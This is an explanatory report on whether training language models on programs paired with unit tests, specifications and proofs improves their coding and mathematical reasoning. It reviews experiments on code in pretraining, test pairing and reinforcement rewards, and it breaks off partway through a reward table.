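# Does training language models on code and its tests improve their reasoning about formal correctness?

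## Background: tests, specifications and proofs

Large language models learn by predicting text, and a good part of that text is computer code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts code's usual share at 10 to 30 per cent. Unlike most writing, code can be checked by a machine. Programmers routinely keep a program together with small tests that run it and compare the result with the right answer. A minority also write down in a formal language what the program must do, and prove that it does so. Researchers have trained models on these checks, sometimes as text to imitate and sometimes as a source of reward. Such training might only make a model better at programming, or it might also teach something more general about correctness, which would help with mathematics and with proofs that a computer checks.

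In this report, a program is formally correct if it matches a precise statement of what it should do.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

Linear search takes an array `a` (a numbered list of values) and a value `x`, and looks for `x` one position at a time. It returns the position of the first match, counting from 0. If `x` does not occur, it returns the array's length, which is not the position of any element. In the programming language Python:

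```
def find(a, x):
    i = 0
    while i < len(a):
        if a[i] == x:
            return i
        i = i + 1
    return i
```

A *unit test* checks that a program gives the expected result on one chosen input. For example, one test checks that searching `[4,7,9]` for 7 returns 1, and another checks that searching the same array for 2 returns 3, the array's length. The program above passes both tests.

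Suppose another programmer starts from the right-hand end instead:

```
def find_from_right(a, x):
    i = len(a) - 1
    while i >= 0:
        if a[i] == x:
            return i
        i = i - 1
    return len(a)
```

This version also returns 1 and 3, so it passes. But on the array `[5,5]` with `x` equal to 5, it returns 1, although the first match is at index 0. Neither test included a repeated value, so the tests couldn't distinguish the two programs.

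A third test, on `[5,5]`, would catch this mistake. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) describes tests as partial executable specifications, which can specify tie-breaking or boundary behaviour better than a short description in English. They are only partial because a program can pass any finite list of tests by storing the expected answers, yet be wrong on every other input. Real mistakes are less extreme, but some still get past real test suites, which becomes a serious problem when passing the tests earns a reward.

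Computer scientists have criticized reliance on testing since at least the 1960s. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) observed that a programmer tries a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believes that it will always work. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Edsger Dijkstra said that testing is good at revealing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

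### The specification, the invariant and the proof

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must guarantee for every permitted input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same linear search as an example in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They write it in Dafny, a programming language with specifications built in, and give it three *postconditions*, statements that must hold when the program ends. In these, `i` is the returned position, `a.Length` is the array's length, and `==>` means "implies".

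The first postcondition, `0 <= i <= a.Length`, keeps the answer between 0 and the array's length. The second, `i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x`, requires any answer less than the length to be a position that holds `x`. The third, `forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x`, requires every position before the answer to hold a value other than `x`. The answer must therefore be the *first* match, and the program may return the array's length only when `x` is nowhere in the array. Without the third postcondition, a program that always returned `a.Length` would meet the specification.

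The right-to-left version breaks the third postcondition. On `[5,5]` it returns 1, so position 0 must not hold 5, and it does.

Whether that counts as a bug depends on the specification. Dafny's introductory guide also has a linear search, but with a looser specification. A non-negative result must be a position where the value occurs, and a negative result must mean that the value is absent. The specification doesn't require the first match, so a program that searched from the right would also be correct, provided it returned −1 for a missing value.

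A specification may also contain *preconditions*, which must hold before the program runs. Linear search needs none, since it works on any array, including an empty one. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it looks in, requires the array to be sorted. Hoare wrote $P\{Q\}R$ to mean that if the precondition $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, then $R$ is true when $Q$ finishes.

Such a claim is hard to prove because the loop may run any number of times, and the proof has to cover every case. The usual solution is a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. Ma and colleagues give two for the left-to-right search, and with them the proof takes a few lines. The first is `0 <= i <= a.Length`, so `i` stays within bounds. The second is `forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x`, which means that no position already passed holds `x`.

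- Before the loop, `i` is 0. It is within bounds, and no positions come before it, so the second invariant has nothing to rule out.
- Suppose both invariants hold at the start of a pass. The loop condition gives `i < a.Length`. If `a[i]` is not `x`, the program adds 1 to `i`. The new `i` is at most the length, and the one position just passed does not hold `x`, so both invariants still hold.
- If `a[i]` is `x`, the program returns `i`. The second postcondition is true because the program has just compared the two values, and the invariants supply the other two.
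- If the loop runs to its end, `i` is no longer less than the length. By the first invariant it is not more than the length either, so it equals the length. The second invariant now covers the whole array: `x` is absent, and the answer is right.

Apart from the early return, this is Hoare's rule for loops. If one pass of the body $S$, begun with the invariant $P$ and the loop condition $B$ both true, leaves $P$ true, then $P$ is still true when the loop stops, and $B$ is false:

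$$\text{from } P \wedge B\,\{S\}\,P \text{ infer } P\,\{\textbf{while } B \textbf{ do } S\}\,\neg B \wedge P$$

Hoare's rules do not establish whether the loop stops. It must stop because the distance from `i` to the end of the array shrinks by 1 on each pass and cannot go below zero.

For the right-to-left version, the natural invariant is that no position to the *right* of `i` holds `x`. When the program finds a match and returns, the third postcondition requires a fact about the positions to the left, which the program has not checked. The same proof attempt therefore fails at this step, exposing the bug that the two tests missed.

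Let $P(v)$ mean that the program's result is correct on input $v$. A test checks $P(v)$ for one $v$. A specification requires $\forall v\, P(v)$, where $v$ ranges over every permitted input, and a proof establishes that this holds. One failed test refutes the general statement, but passed tests can't establish it unless they cover every input, which is impossible here because there are infinitely many arrays to search.

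### Program verifiers and proof assistants

Few people write these proofs by hand. A *program verifier*, such as Dafny or Verus (a tool for Rust), tries to prove automatically that a program meets its specification. It turns the program, the specification and the invariants into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to a general-purpose solver. The programmer supplies hints, especially the loop invariants, which can be hard to find.

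A verifier can reject a correct program. Gobra's *Loop Invariants*, a tutorial for a verifier for Go programs, includes a correct linear search. When the second invariant is removed, Gobra reports that a postcondition might not hold. The program itself is unchanged, but the solver now lacks a fact needed for the proof. According to the Dafny guide, it can be difficult to tell this situation apart from a real mistake.

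In a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, the user writes the proof step by step in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks it. Mathematicians use these systems to prove ordinary theorems, but users can also prove things about programs. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *VERINA*, with a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a description, a program, a specification and tests. They point out that failures in program verifiers are hard to diagnose because the underlying solvers are black boxes, whereas a Lean proof shows its intermediate steps.

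Their results also give good reason to treat writing correct code and proving it correct as separate skills. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tried, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks and a successful proof for 4.9 per cent, with one attempt at each. Models have improved a great deal since. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, could write both the program and enough of a proof to pass the verifier on 97.6 per cent of their held-out Dafny tasks (tasks kept out of training and used only for evaluation). That figure is not directly comparable with o3's 4.9 per cent, because Claude had up to 20 turns of work with the verifier and a solver did much of the proving.

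Neither kind of tool can check whether the specification is the right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

### Where training can happen

Tests, specifications and proofs can be part of a model's training at three stages. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection and acquires most of its abilities. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues this prediction on a much smaller set of chosen demonstrations, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as drawing out and formatting abilities more than creating them. In *reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, for instance by running unit tests or checking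 a proof, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The stages differ greatly in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes openly documented models. For the larger one, pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. A method that rearranges pretraining text is therefore expensive to test properly, which partly explains why there are few clean experiments at that stage.

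### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The modest version of the hypothesis is that training on programs together with their checks improves *test writing and coding*. A model trained this way would more often write a correct `find` or think to test `[5,5]`. Both tasks are close to what the training data already contain, so it would be surprising if the training had no effect.

A stronger claim is that the training improves *reasoning about what programs do*. Given the right-to-left search and the array `[5,5]`, the model would work out that the result is 1 without running the code. Training could plausibly have this effect, because the expected value in a test is the program's behaviour on one input, and predicting it well means following the code.

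The strongest version of the claim is that training on code improves mathematics and formal proof. The argument for it rests on loop invariants, which are statements that stay true after each pass of a loop. Proving that a statement is an invariant is a proof by induction, the standard way of proving something for all whole numbers, so a model that learned to find invariants would be learning some mathematics. This argument is much stronger for specifications than for tests, because unit tests contain only particular cases, without the step from those cases to a claim about all inputs.

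These versions need different evidence. For the first, running the model's programs and tests on held-out problems is enough. The second needs held-out programs whose outputs the model must state without running them. The third needs mathematical tasks that were absent from the training in question. It also needs separate measurements for problems with a checkable final answer and for formal proofs, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, while every step of a formal proof has to pass a check.

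All three also need a proper control, and much of the evidence is weak on this point. The ideal comparison is between two models of the same size, trained for the same length of time on the same program and test files. Each program appears next to its tests in one model's training data, while the files are scattered in the other's, so that only the pairing differs.

In *CAT-LM*, Rao, Jain and colleagues (2023) joined about 1.1 million program files to their matching test files and trained a model on these pairs, along with millions of unpaired files. They compared it with other groups' models, which differed in many other ways, and with the same model when it could not see the program under test. These comparisons are useful, but neither includes an otherwise identical model trained without the pairing. The program also always came before its tests, and the model reads from left to right,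 so the pairing could help it predict tests from programs but not programs from tests.

Holding the amount of code equal matters. Zhao and colleagues removed standalone programs from a pretraining collection and replaced them with other kinds of text, keeping the total fixed. Programming performance got worse, but performance on difficult mathematics improved. If code by itself can lower mathematics scores, then comparing a model trained on paired code with one that saw less code mixes two effects, which may well work in opposite directions.

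Reinforcement learning experiments need their own control, because a model's score can rise even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found a similar gain from random rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a Llama model gained little or got worse. One suspected cause is that the test problems had leaked into the Qwen model's earlier training data. Showing that rewards for passing tests improve mathematics therefore requires a random-reward run for comparison, more than one family of base model, and problems that the models cannot have seen before.

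## Does code in the training data improve mathematical reasoning?

The benefit of pairing programs with tests is whatever it adds beyond training on programs alone. Many researchers believe that ordinary code improves language models' general reasoning. For mathematics, the evidence is mixed. Some small models gained a little from code, but the experiment by Zhao and colleagues points the other way.

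### Where the belief came from

Models trained on code often did well at step-by-step reasoning, but they also differed from other models in size, data and training settings. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of code directly in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* They trained a model on Chinese text and about 50 gigabytes of Python, then compared it with an existing text-only model of the same size, 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model with code did better on tests of logic, law, science and analogies, by between 0.1 and 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was in logic, where every reported score is a multiple of 1/22, so the gain may be just one more right answer out of 22.

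Adding code only during fine-tuning improved the 2.6-billion-parameter model on logic and law but made it worse on science and analogies. The researchers concluded that pretraining was the better stage for adding code.

None of these tests was mathematical. The comparison was also uneven, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* The model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the text-only model was trained on about 26.5 billion.

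Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all of the data. The average score on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language peaked at 25 per cent code, where it was 3.4 per cent higher than without code. Factual knowledge got worse as code replaced text. Training on code first and then mostly on text gave a larger gain in reasoning, 8.8 per cent over a text-only model.

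Those percentages are relative to the starting score, so small changes to low scores look large. For example, in the one mathematics result from Aryabumi and colleagues, their best model scored 4.12 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while the model they compared it with scored 2.9 per cent. That is a relative gain of 42 per cent but only 1.2 percentage points.

Better evidence on mathematics came from a fair comparison in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, then trained each on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The copy that started with code did slightly better, scoring 21.9 per cent on GSM8K against 19.1 for the other, and 15.3 against 14.4 on MATH, a set of harder competition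 problems.

The order of training mattered. When the team mixed code and mathematics in a single stage, the model scored 17.6 per cent on GSM8K and 12.1 per cent on MATH. A model trained on the same amount of mathematics, without the 400 billion tokens of code, scored 20.5 and 13.1 per cent. The team guessed that such a small model could not absorb code and mathematics at once.

Those scores are for answers worked out in words. When the models could instead write a Python program to calculate the answer, the mixed model was far ahead, with 19.7 per cent on GSM8K against 11.4. That is less surprising, since the task partly involves writing working code.

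### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

A developer can make room for code by cutting other text, or can keep all the text and train for longer. Petty and colleagues tried both, with models of 374 million parameters and five training runs for each setting. In their "competitive" design, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90 per cent of the text. In their "additive" design, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of text, with code on top. If $m$ is the share of code, the total is then

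$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m}$$

so a model with half code trains on twice as many tokens. To separate the effect of code from that of longer training, they also trained text-only models on the larger totals.

Arithmetic improved with code in both designs, and it improved more for longer numbers. In the competitive design, scores peaked when code made up 40 to 50 per cent of the data, then tended to fall. But the questions were multiple-choice arithmetic, which is very different from writing proofs. One question asks for 68824 times 42716 and offers seven answers, including "banana" and "house". The right answer must end in 84, because 24 times 16 is 384, and only one option does. A model could therefore improve on such questions without being able to multiply large numbers.

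A second result from Petty and colleagues is closer to formal reasoning. They fine-tuned their models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, then tested them on sentence structures left out of the fine-tuning. On the easier of the task's two versions, their fitted trend in the competitive design shows accuracy rising by 14.7 percentage points as code goes from none of the pretraining data to all of it. The models were getting better at working out who did what to whom. The share of outputs with balanced brackets barely changed, which counts against the researchers' suspicion that code had only taught the models to close their brackets.

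Code lowered accuracy on general knowledge, the meanings of parts of words, and rewriting active English sentences in the passive. Across all the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code increased the spread of the results and raised the top quarter of the trends, but the change in the average was not statistically significant.

### Removing only the standalone programs

In all of these studies, "code" was a mixture. Files from public repositories contain comments in English, and Aryabumi and colleagues also counted Markdown, HTML and CSS, which are used for documentation and web pages. Zhao and colleagues separated code from mixed material by sorting about 10 trillion tokens into seven parts: web text, code, mixed code and prose, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code part held only standalone functions and scripts, mainly from GitHub, without comments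 or explanations. The mixed part, which they call Code-NL (for "natural language"), held documents such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, where code alternates with explanations or derivations.

They trained one model on all the data and another on everything except the code part. To replace the missing code, they sampled the six remaining parts more heavily, in proportion to their size. Code-NL stayed in the training data for both models. Both were mixture-of-experts models with 64 "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token.

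The model trained with code was better at programming, but its mathematics scores were on average 14.38 per cent lower than those of the model without code. Its score on GSM8K was 0.4 per cent higher, but on harder problems its scores were lower, by 22.64 per cent on MATH, 47.16 per cent on OlympiadBench (problems at the level of mathematical olympiads) and 71.53 per cent on Minerva-Math.

Zhao and colleagues do not say whether these are relative changes or percentage points, but they must be relative. A drop of 71.53 points on Minerva-Math would mean that the model without code scored at least 71.53 per cent. They also trained four other models with and without code, and none of those scored above 18.01 on that test. If the two scores were about 14 and 4, for instance, the drop would be 10 points, or 71 per cent in relative terms.

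The results for the four other models are in plain percentages. In each cell, the score with code comes first and the score without it second.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 36.2 / 38.5 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 31.6 / 32.9 |
| 5 billion parameters | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 45.1 / 46.6 |
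| 1 billion parameters | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 20.1 / 25.1 |

All four models had lower average and MATH-500 scores with code, as in the main experiment. But all four did better with code on OlympiadBench, which had shown one of the largest drops in the main experiment, so the claim that code hurts most on the hardest problems is shaky. The differences in the average are also modest, between 1.3 and 5 points. Some averages outside mathematics are identical to two decimal places for the models with 32 and 16 experts, although the individual scores differ. That looks like a copying error, and it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

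Even a solid drop would not mean that code harms mathematical performance, because removing code also makes room for more mathematics. Suppose that code made up 20 per cent of the tokens. Removing it and scaling up the rest gives every other part $1/(1-0.2) = 1.25$ times as many tokens, so the model without code sees 25 per cent more mathematics and 25 per cent more of the mixed documents. The experiment therefore compares standalone programs with the data that replaced them, and it found that the replacement data helped mathematical performance more. That is useful to a developer with a fixed budget. To show harm, an experiment would have to add code while holding the amount of mathematics constant. The single-stage run in *DeepSeekMath* did this and found a drop, but the model was small, and the same code helped when the model was trained on it before the mathematics.

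Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse, removing the mathematics data and keeping the code. In the main experiment, mathematics data raised scores on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, by 37.11 per cent. It lowered them by 17.30 per cent on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output for an input, or find an input that yields a given output, without running the program. The four other models all did better on CRUXEval with mathematics data, and only one did better on CodeForces, which doesn't support the idea that mathematics helps a model to write programs but not to follow them. Code had a much clearer effect on CRUXEval, raising the score in all four models, from 10.6 to 24.8 per cent in the one with 32 experts.

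### Mathematics that looks like code

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the gains earlier researchers saw came from documents in the training data that lay out reasoning step by step, rather than from standalone programs. To collect such documents, they trained a small text classifier to tell 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, then used it to pick out the documents in their mathematics collection that most resembled code. They called these documents "cognitive scaffolds".

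Their illustration is a solution to the problem of finding every integer $n$ for which $n^2+n+1$ divides $n^5+n^2+1$. Write $d$ for $n^2+n+1$. The solution has numbered steps with indented lines, and each step uses the one before:

- Since $n^3-1=(n-1)d$, the remainder of $n^3$ on division by $d$ is the same as that of 1.
- Therefore $n^5$ can be replaced by $n^2$, and $d$ must divide $2n^2+1$.
- Subtracting $2d$ leaves $-2n-1$, so $d$ must divide $2n+1$, which is possible for only a few small values of $n$.

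There is no program here to run, but the text is laid out much like one.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced part of their ordinary mathematics text with these documents, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56 per cent on average. They rose by 23.17 per cent on MATH and 47.78 per cent on OlympiadBench but fell by 6.29 per cent on GSM8K. Programming scores fell by about 1 per cent.

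This is fairly good evidence that a model can benefit from code-like text with no executable meaning, but weaker evidence that the layout is what helps. The selected documents were more than five times as long as those in the comparison collection and contained more steps of derivation. Perhaps long, complete solutions are better training material, and the classifier happened to find them. A comparison with equally long solutions in ordinary paragraphs would help settle this. The team checked the selected documents for leftover code and stray formatting, but reported no search for copies of the test problems.

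*MathCoder2* (2024) offers some support for mixing code with explanation. In one experiment, the team further pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning steps in words, on code translated from those steps, or on each step paired with its code. The paired version gave the best results, but it contained the material from both of the others, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

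### Form, wording and behaviour

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can more easily vary the code itself. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two sets of 120,000 requests and answers, one with answers in code and the other entirely in prose. They ran 3,331 experiments on models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

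Waheed and colleagues compared four versions of each starting model: one with no fine-tuning, and three fine-tuned on code, prose, or half of each. The code and prose sets match in size and format but differ in content, since the programming requests and the general ones came from different collections. One of the two versions trained on code came out best on 86 per cent of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and on 64 per cent of the language tasks. The 64 per cent isn't impressive, since one of those two versions would come out best half the time if all four were equally good.

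In a more informative set of experiments, the team kept the programming requests but altered the answers. They changed the code's form by removing all spaces and line breaks, or by having another model rewrite the programs as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), flowcharts, numbered steps in English, or an invented programming language. They changed its wording by giving variables meaningless names, replacing keywords such as `if` and `return` with nonsense, and deleting the comments or swapping them for irrelevant ones.

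Nearly every change to the code made the fine-tuned models worse than those trained on the original. Changes to form did more damage than changes to wording, especially in mathematics and programming. On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real programs or better, while numbered steps in English generally worked worst. Code with absurd or misleading comments still worked surprisingly well. The choice of programming language had a small effect. Models trained on languages such as Java and Rust did better at mathematics than those trained on Python or JavaScript, and Waheed and colleagues suggest that the more detailed structure of languages like Java and Rust helps.

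These results fit the scaffold experiment. In both, visible, regular structure seems to matter more than whether a computer could run the text. But the starting models had already seen code in pretraining, so the experiments show only the effect of training on a little more code, not what the models first learned from it.

Waheed and colleagues also never deliberately changed what a program computes while leaving its form intact, which is the most important alteration for the question of correctness. The two linear searches from the background section, for example, are equally well structured, but only one is correct. The study did not test whether a model learns more from the correct version of a program than from a wrong one. It also used another model to grade the programs that the models wrote, without running them, because the small models often wrote code that would not run.

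### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things, including different kinds of code. Petty and colleagues left the comments in, and speculated that having a description next to the code it describes might be an important part of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues removed the comments, and kept documents that mix text and code in the training data for both of their models. If explanations beside code are what help, the first experiment could detect that benefit, but the second excluded it by design. Consistent with this, Aryabumi and colleagues found that replacing 15 per cent of a pure-code collection with GitHub issues, question-and-answer threads and notebooks improved reasoning in ordinary language by 6.3 per cent but made programming 9.4 per cent worse.

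The experiments also compared code with different text. In *DeepSeekMath*, code replaced general text while the amount of mathematics stayed the same. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, more mathematics filled part of the space left by removing code. The results can both be true, because code may prepare a model for mathematics better than general web text does, but less well than a mixture with extra mathematics.

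The studies used "reasoning" for tasks ranging from completing everyday sentences to solving olympiad problems. A gain on everyday sentences is poor evidence about olympiad problems, especially when GSM8K and MATH respond so differently within a single experiment. None of the comparisons with and without code measured formal proofs. They also all trained models to imitate text, and reinforcement learning on coding problems may work differently.

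From these experiments, I think code in general gives a small, unreliable benefit, and I see no good evidence that standalone programs help with difficult mathematics.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of tests. Public code collections include test files, but no one in these studies separated them out or paired them with the programs they check. The closest data is a set of Python problems and solutions that Aryabumi and colleagues describe as formally verified. When it replaced 10 per cent of the code in a code-only collection, reasoning in ordinary language improved by 9 per cent and programming by 44.9 per cent. Viraat Aryabumi said in VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* that the solutions were generated from problem statements and then verified, but he did not explain how. The new data also differed from the old in being synthetic,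 entirely in Python, and organized around clear problems. To find out whether verification mattered, the team would have needed to train a second model on unverified solutions of the same kind.

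## Training on programs paired with their tests

The most direct way to teach a model how tests relate to programs is to put each program and its tests in the same training document. The model can then use the program to predict the tests that follow it. For example, if a test searches `[4,7,9]` for 7, the model can work out the expected result of 1 from the code instead of guessing.

### The program first, then its tests

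CAT-LM, which Rao and colleagues trained in 2023, is small and old by current standards, but it applies the idea of pairing programs with tests very literally. They collected about 197,000 Python and Java projects from GitHub and paired program files with test files by name. For a program file called `bank`, they looked for a test file called `test_bank`, `bank_test`, `bankTest` or `Testbank`. If none existed, they took the test file with the most similar name, provided the similarity score was above 0.85. This gave 1.16 million pairs. Some are probably wrong, because a test file with a matching name may not test that program.

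The team joined each program and its tests into one document, with the program first and a special token between them. These and the unpaired files came to 14.4 million documents, of which 8 per cent were pairs.

Most code models of the time had a context window of 2,048 tokens, which would have fit 35 per cent of the pairs of programs and tests. Rao and colleagues chose a window of 8,192 tokens, which fit about 82 per cent, and split longer pairs into pieces. They trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 60 billion tokens in 18 days, on a budget of $20,000.

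Since the program always comes first, the pairing directly affects only how the model predicts tests. For a program $c$ and its tests $t$, training on the joined document raises

$$\log p(c,t) = \log p(c) + \log p(t \mid c)$$

while training on the two files separately raises $\log p(c) + \log p(t)$. Pairing could still improve the model's programs indirectly, if predicting expected values taught it more about what code does.

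To evaluate the model, the team took projects kept out of training and asked for the first test in a file, the last test, or an extra test for a file that was already complete. They ran each generated test and counted those that passed, once with the program in view and once with it hidden. These are the totals for both languages:

| Task | Attempts | Passed, program in view | Passed, program hidden |
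|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1,390 | 66 | 40 |
| Last test | 1,110 | 94 | 93 |
| Extra test | 1,500 | 115 | 124 |

Seeing the program helped only when the model was writing the first test. In the other two tasks, the existing tests already show how to call the program, and a model can produce another passing test by copying one of them, though the copy catches no new mistakes. In one example that Rao and colleagues examined, CAT-LM copied the previous test and changed only its name.

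CAT-LM also outperformed larger models, writing 275 passing tests, compared with 237 for a CodeGen model with 16 billion parameters and 167 for StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion. But CAT-LM wrote 257 passing tests even with the program hidden, so reading the program explains little of its lead. The lead might come from training on programs paired with their tests, or from the choice of projects and languages. The cause is unclear because the team did not compare CAT-LM with an otherwise identical model trained without the pairing. They evaluated it only on writing tests, not on writing programs, mathematics or proofs.

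### Examples first, then the program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used the opposite order in a much simpler setting. Their programs steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. The programs have no loops or conditions. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training document listed the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. In effect, the model was trained to write a program that passed five given unit tests.

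The model had 350 million parameters and was trained from scratch. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the programs it wrote for 10,000 new sets of examples were correct, meaning that they turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. Because the training programs were random, the commands alone contained almost no information about what they do, so whatever the model learned about their meaning must have come from the examples.

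Jin and Rinard then tested whether the model kept track of the robot while writing, since the training text never showed the intermediate grids. They used *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activations. After each command, the probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The best probe averaged 82.3 per cent accuracy.

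High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the model was tracking the robot. The activations might contain only the starting grid and the commands so far, and the probe, which is trained on the right answers, might learn to run the commands itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to recover these states from the same activations. If the activations held only the starting grid and the commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

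| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes did worse in every case, which supports the view that the model represented the real states. The larger drops, which came from reassigning all five commands, are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because four of the reassigned commands turn the robot, compared with two in the real language. Its direction therefore changes more often and is probably harder to recover whatever the model represents. Swapping left and right is a fairer control because it leaves the number of turns and moves unchanged. With that swap, the drop is between 1.7 and 5.9 points. It is smallest for the most powerful probe, as one would expect if that probe computes part of the state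 itself.

I think the experiment shows that a model trained only to predict text can learn part of what commands do from input-output examples. This is important for the hypothesis, but the experiment leaves out what makes correctness hard to prove. Its programs have no loops, so proving them correct requires no loop invariants. A program also counted as correct if it passed the five examples, even if it would fail on another grid.

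### How much can examples teach?

The experiment addressed an argument made in 2020 by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. One of their examples was programming languages, since source code does not contain its own outputs. They accepted that unit tests might provide the missing information, but only to a learner designed to recognize and interpret them. Jin and Rinard trained a model that was not designed to do this.

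*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what even a perfect learner could learn from tests. The learner can check, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If each expression keeps the same value in every context where it is valid, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can label any expression by its value after a finite number of checks. It tries strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then uses that string as the label, so `2+2` and `4` get the same label.

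In most programming languages, a name can have different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of such languages in which no finite number of questions is enough to identify the language. The languages differ in the value of a constant `M`, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner can check whether `n < M` for one value of `n` at a time. If the answer is always yes, `M` may be infinite or larger than every number tried. Similarly, passing many tests does not establish that a program is correct on every input. Jin and Rinard reply that the theorem's assumptions do not hold in their setting. The theorem also concerns perfect knowledge of a language, and a model could reason well about most programs without that.

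Later research has extended the experiment more than disputed it. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) recasts it in causal terms, treating the robot's intermediate states as hidden variables between the first grid and the last. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 large models could follow new meanings for symbols, using programs in a small C-like language and formal rules for every symbol. Under the usual rules, the models predicted up to 90 per cent of final states correctly. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed, for example so that `+` meant subtraction, and when the programs became more complex. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model may learn one set of meanings from data and still reason poorly with another.

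Models also use visible tests inconsistently. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* describes an experiment with instructions that have two reasonable readings. For example, a program written to "remove duplicates from a list" could keep the original order or sort the result. The tests showed which reading was wanted. Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the five models, wrote the right program for both readings in 65.8 per cent of cases. It succeeded every time when the researchers stated the intended reading in words, so it could write both programs but often failed to get that reading from the tests.

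The same researchers compared sets of three tests that were good at catching faulty programs with sets that were bad at it. The good sets caught 30.3 percentage points more of the errors, but showing them to a model improved its programs by at most about one point, which could be chance. Tests that are useful for checking a program may therefore help a model little when it only reads them, which is a reason to run them during training.

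### Training a test writer and a code writer together

A model that imitates test files will learn to write typical tests, including weak ones. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model for writing tests that catch mistakes. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests.

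For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on trusted tests that came with the problem. A program earns one point for each trusted test it passes. If it passes all of them it counts as right, and otherwise as wrong. The reward for a new test is then

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail it}, & \text{if every right program passes} \\ -(\text{number of wrong programs that pass it}), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

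For the linear search from the background section, the model might write three programs: the correct `find`, the faulty `find_from_right`, and a useless program that always returns the array's length.

| Test | `find` | `find_from_right` | Always the length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[4,7,9]`, search for 2, expect 3 | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| `[4,7,9]`, search for 7, expect 1 | pass | pass | fail | 1 |
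| `[5,5]`, search for 5, expect 0 | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
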